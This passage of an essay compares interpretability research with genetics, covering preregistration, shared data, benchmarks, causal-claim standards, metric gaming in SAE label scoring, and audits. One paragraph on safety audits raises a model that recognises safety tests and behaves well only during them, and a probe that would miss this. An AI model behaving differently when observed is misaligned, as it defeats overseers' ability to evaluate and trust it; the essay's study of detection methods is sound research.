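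Eftekharizadeh then scrambled the labels for which option the expert had named, and used the same procedure to find a new direction. This direction carried no information about the expert's choice, but it produced 61% to 76% of the original effect. Most of the effect therefore did not depend on the expert's choice. Dudbridge and Gusnanto's randomly labelled "cases" served the same purpose.

A fourth model passed the test on one measure, but the changes along the real and control directions differed in size, which could explain the result. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments haven't established whether explanations use the expert's statement.

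### Preregistration and shared data

Several interpretability researchers preregistered their studies in 2026, and the results suggest that their predictions had a real chance of being wrong. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of networks made by merging other networks, registered 14 predictions, of which seven held, four failed and three had mixed results. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the opposite of what it had predicted about the geometry of SAE features in Gemma. By contrast, nearly all the first reports of candidate-gene interactions were positive.

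But preregistration is less convincing for studies of networks than for studies of people. A new genetic sample takes years to collect, while anyone can download a network, run an experiment in minutes and then register the result as a prediction. A public timestamp can't rule this out. It would be safer to make predictions about a network that doesn't exist yet, or about prompts that someone else will write.

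Plans also change as researchers learn more. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* revised its plan several times, once after the first results came in. It left the verdict on those results unchanged and kept every version of the plan, so readers can check what the researchers knew when they made each prediction.

To match the summary data that geneticists share, interpretability researchers would publish a score for every component or feature, including those with no effect, along with their prompts and code. Even when researchers share a lot, they can leave out details that others need. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reanalysed label scores from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE features. Neuronpedia had stored each verdict but not the words the test had marked in each passage, so Chen had to reconstruct them.

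Shared benchmarks go further by testing every method on the same models and tasks. *MIB* (Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, 2025) has a public leaderboard with two tracks, one for methods that find circuits and one for methods that find where a network stores a particular variable, such as the answer to an intermediate step. On the second track, SAE features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations.

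High leaderboard scores can also be misleading. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results on the second track of a competition based on MIB. Sutter and colleagues found that flexible non-linear maps can succeed even on random networks, so some of the improvement may come from the methods' flexibility. Testing the winning methods on a random network would show how much of the improvement does.

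None of this helps outsiders check claims about models whose weights companies keep private. Some genetic data is restricted too, but geneticists can often test a finding in another sample of people, while outsiders have no substitute for a private model.

### Rules for causal claims

Geneticists have rules for when researchers may call a variant causal. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, propose a similar norm, borrowed from economics. Researchers should say whether a claim is causal, what kind of evidence supports it and what assumptions it needs. They should also test at least one assumption and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions were wrong.

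Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching: the chosen components include every route to the behaviour, patching doesn't activate routes that the network doesn't normally use, and the score measures the ability in question. The IOI circuit shows why each matters. Backup heads can provide other routes, patching a direction can activate a normally unused route and make the network appear to rely on it, and GPT-2 small's accuracy depends on whether the right name has to outscore just one other name or every other token.

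None of the ten papers Lin and Liu examined had a section on assumptions, although six discussed some. Five treated a good score, such as high faithfulness, as causal evidence without saying what else had to be true. Lin and Liu picked the papers deliberately, so the figures don't represent the field. They also report that none of the ten contained a falsifiability test, which seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, whose prediction about repeating the second name could easily have failed.

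Their second audit covered 30 papers and again found no such section. But its two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section on assumptions is unlikely to appear. They agreed only 57% of the time about how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu take this disagreement as a sign that current papers are unclear, though the coding rules may have been unclear too.

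Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, take their rules from neuroscience. They ask researchers to separate several questions: whether the right thing to study is a neuron, a circuit or something larger; whether the network uses the information found there; what the component does with it; how the components depend on each other; and what stays the same in other networks. Each answer also depends on the method of measurement.

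One of their examples resembles the difference between knockdowns and mutants. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden change disrupts other regions, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the silenced region does. Ablation may exaggerate a component's role in the same way.

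Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* offers a more formal system. It assesses whether the claimed mechanism is a clear concept, whether the measurements are reliable, whether the evidence is causal, whether the result generalises and whether the description matches the evidence. A claim then receives a grade from "Proposed" to "Validated". According to the site, no published paper has reached the top grade. The system reports each weakness separately, so a high score on one test can't hide the lack of another. For example, the site mentions an impressive-looking intervention score of 0.48, which is only slightly above the 0.44 that random vectors scored.

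Barez and colleagues recommend a similar protocol. Researchers choose the behaviour and the criteria for success, set baselines, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings. They then report faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal evidence and how well people understand the explanation, along with any failures. Barez and colleagues admit that the cut-offs may be arbitrary and that a full evaluation could cost too much for large models.

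Lan and colleagues would let standards develop gradually. They propose a public platform where researchers post replications, criticisms and negative results, which are now scattered across forums and social media. The community would turn the most useful checks into guidelines and track which claims depend on which evidence, so that readers get a warning when an assumption fails. One precedent they draw on is MIAME, a standard in biology for reporting experiments that measure the activity of many genes. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform will work only if researchers use it, and it has no users yet.

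All of these proposals are sensible, but none comes with evidence that claims meeting its standards are more likely to replicate. Geneticists came to trust the genome-wide threshold because findings that passed it replicated. Researchers could test the new standards by grading published circuits against them and then looking for those circuits in retrained networks.

### Objections to stricter standards

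Young fields need room to explore, and strict rules could discourage unusual ideas. Lan and colleagues agree that interpretability benefited from starting without standards, and recommend only minimal, revisable ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which aims to find hypotheses, from its framework. The trouble with candidate genes came from building a large literature on early findings before anyone had tested them properly, not from exploration alone.

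Some researchers think usefulness is a better test than replication. They argue that if a method helps to steer a model or detect dangerous requests, its account of the mechanism doesn't have to be exactly right. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved in this direction. The argument is largely correct for practical tools. Polygenic scores can likewise be useful without identifying any causal gene.

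But measuring usefulness requires many of the same safeguards. Lan and colleagues point out that someone still has to define good steering and check that the benchmark resembles real use. Devbunova's ordinary probe would have seemed very useful to anyone who tested it only on benchmarks and casual questions. Usefulness also can't establish a claim about mechanism, since a tool may work for reasons its makers don't understand. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, 2026) combines the two ideas by asking that interpretability claims be falsifiable and reproducible and also predict problems before they occur.

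Good evidence supports the objection that people will game any fixed metric. Chen examined a common test of SAE labels. The test gives a language model a label and a passage with some words marked, and the model judges whether the marked words match the label. Half of the score comes from passages where the marked words activate the feature, so the right answer is yes. The other half comes from passages where the words are marked at random, and the right answer is no.

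On features from GPT-2 small, the random selections had an average of 3.6 marked words, while the real ones had 1.9. A rule that used the number of words the test marked in its random selections, but not the label, scored 0.969, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language models scored 0.838. In a preregistered test on 500 new features, a rule that didn't use the count from the random selections still scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

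Chen did not find that published comparisons were wrong. Removing the clue from the marks didn't change the score of the one language model tested this way, so that model probably wasn't using the shortcut. But a scorer trained to do well on the test could learn to ignore the labels. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score possible without the label, and checking that the score falls sharply when labels are shuffled. In a different test without these clues, the scorer's predicted activations correlated with the real ones at 0.331 when it saw the right label and 0.013 when it saw another feature's label.

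Fixed metrics are still better than letting researchers choose a metric after seeing the results. The genome-wide threshold is also a fixed rule, and geneticists combine it with replication and checks for ancestry because no single rule catches every error.

### Safety audits and legal filings

A false claim about a circuit usually wastes some of other researchers' time. It does more harm if a regulator, court or company relies on it. Lan and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, autonomous systems and financial regulation as areas where people need to know which claims to trust.

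Devbunova's results show how an audit could go wrong. An auditor might want to know whether a model recognises safety tests, since a model that does might behave well only during them. Devbunova ran the ordinary probe on 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks, and it classified none of them as tests. This could falsely reassure an auditor, because the probe detects benchmark format, which these prompts probably lack, and would have produced the same result whether or not the model recognised them. Devbunova also warns that regulators could make the opposite error and overestimate a model's awareness because it responds to a familiar layout.

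Non-identifiability is a more serious problem in legal statements. The preregistered study of IOI found that reasonable choices of method often lead to different statements of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. A company could pick the most convenient one without saying anything false about its analysis. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons. If one circuit suggests that a model rejected someone because of their income, and an equally faithful circuit suggests it was because of their address, an explanation that mentions only income is misleading.

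An auditor could reduce this risk by choosing the method and prompts before the company runs the analysis, and by requiring the company to report every explanation that passes. If the explanations differ on the reason for a decision, the company hasn't established the reason, even if every circuit has high faithfulness.
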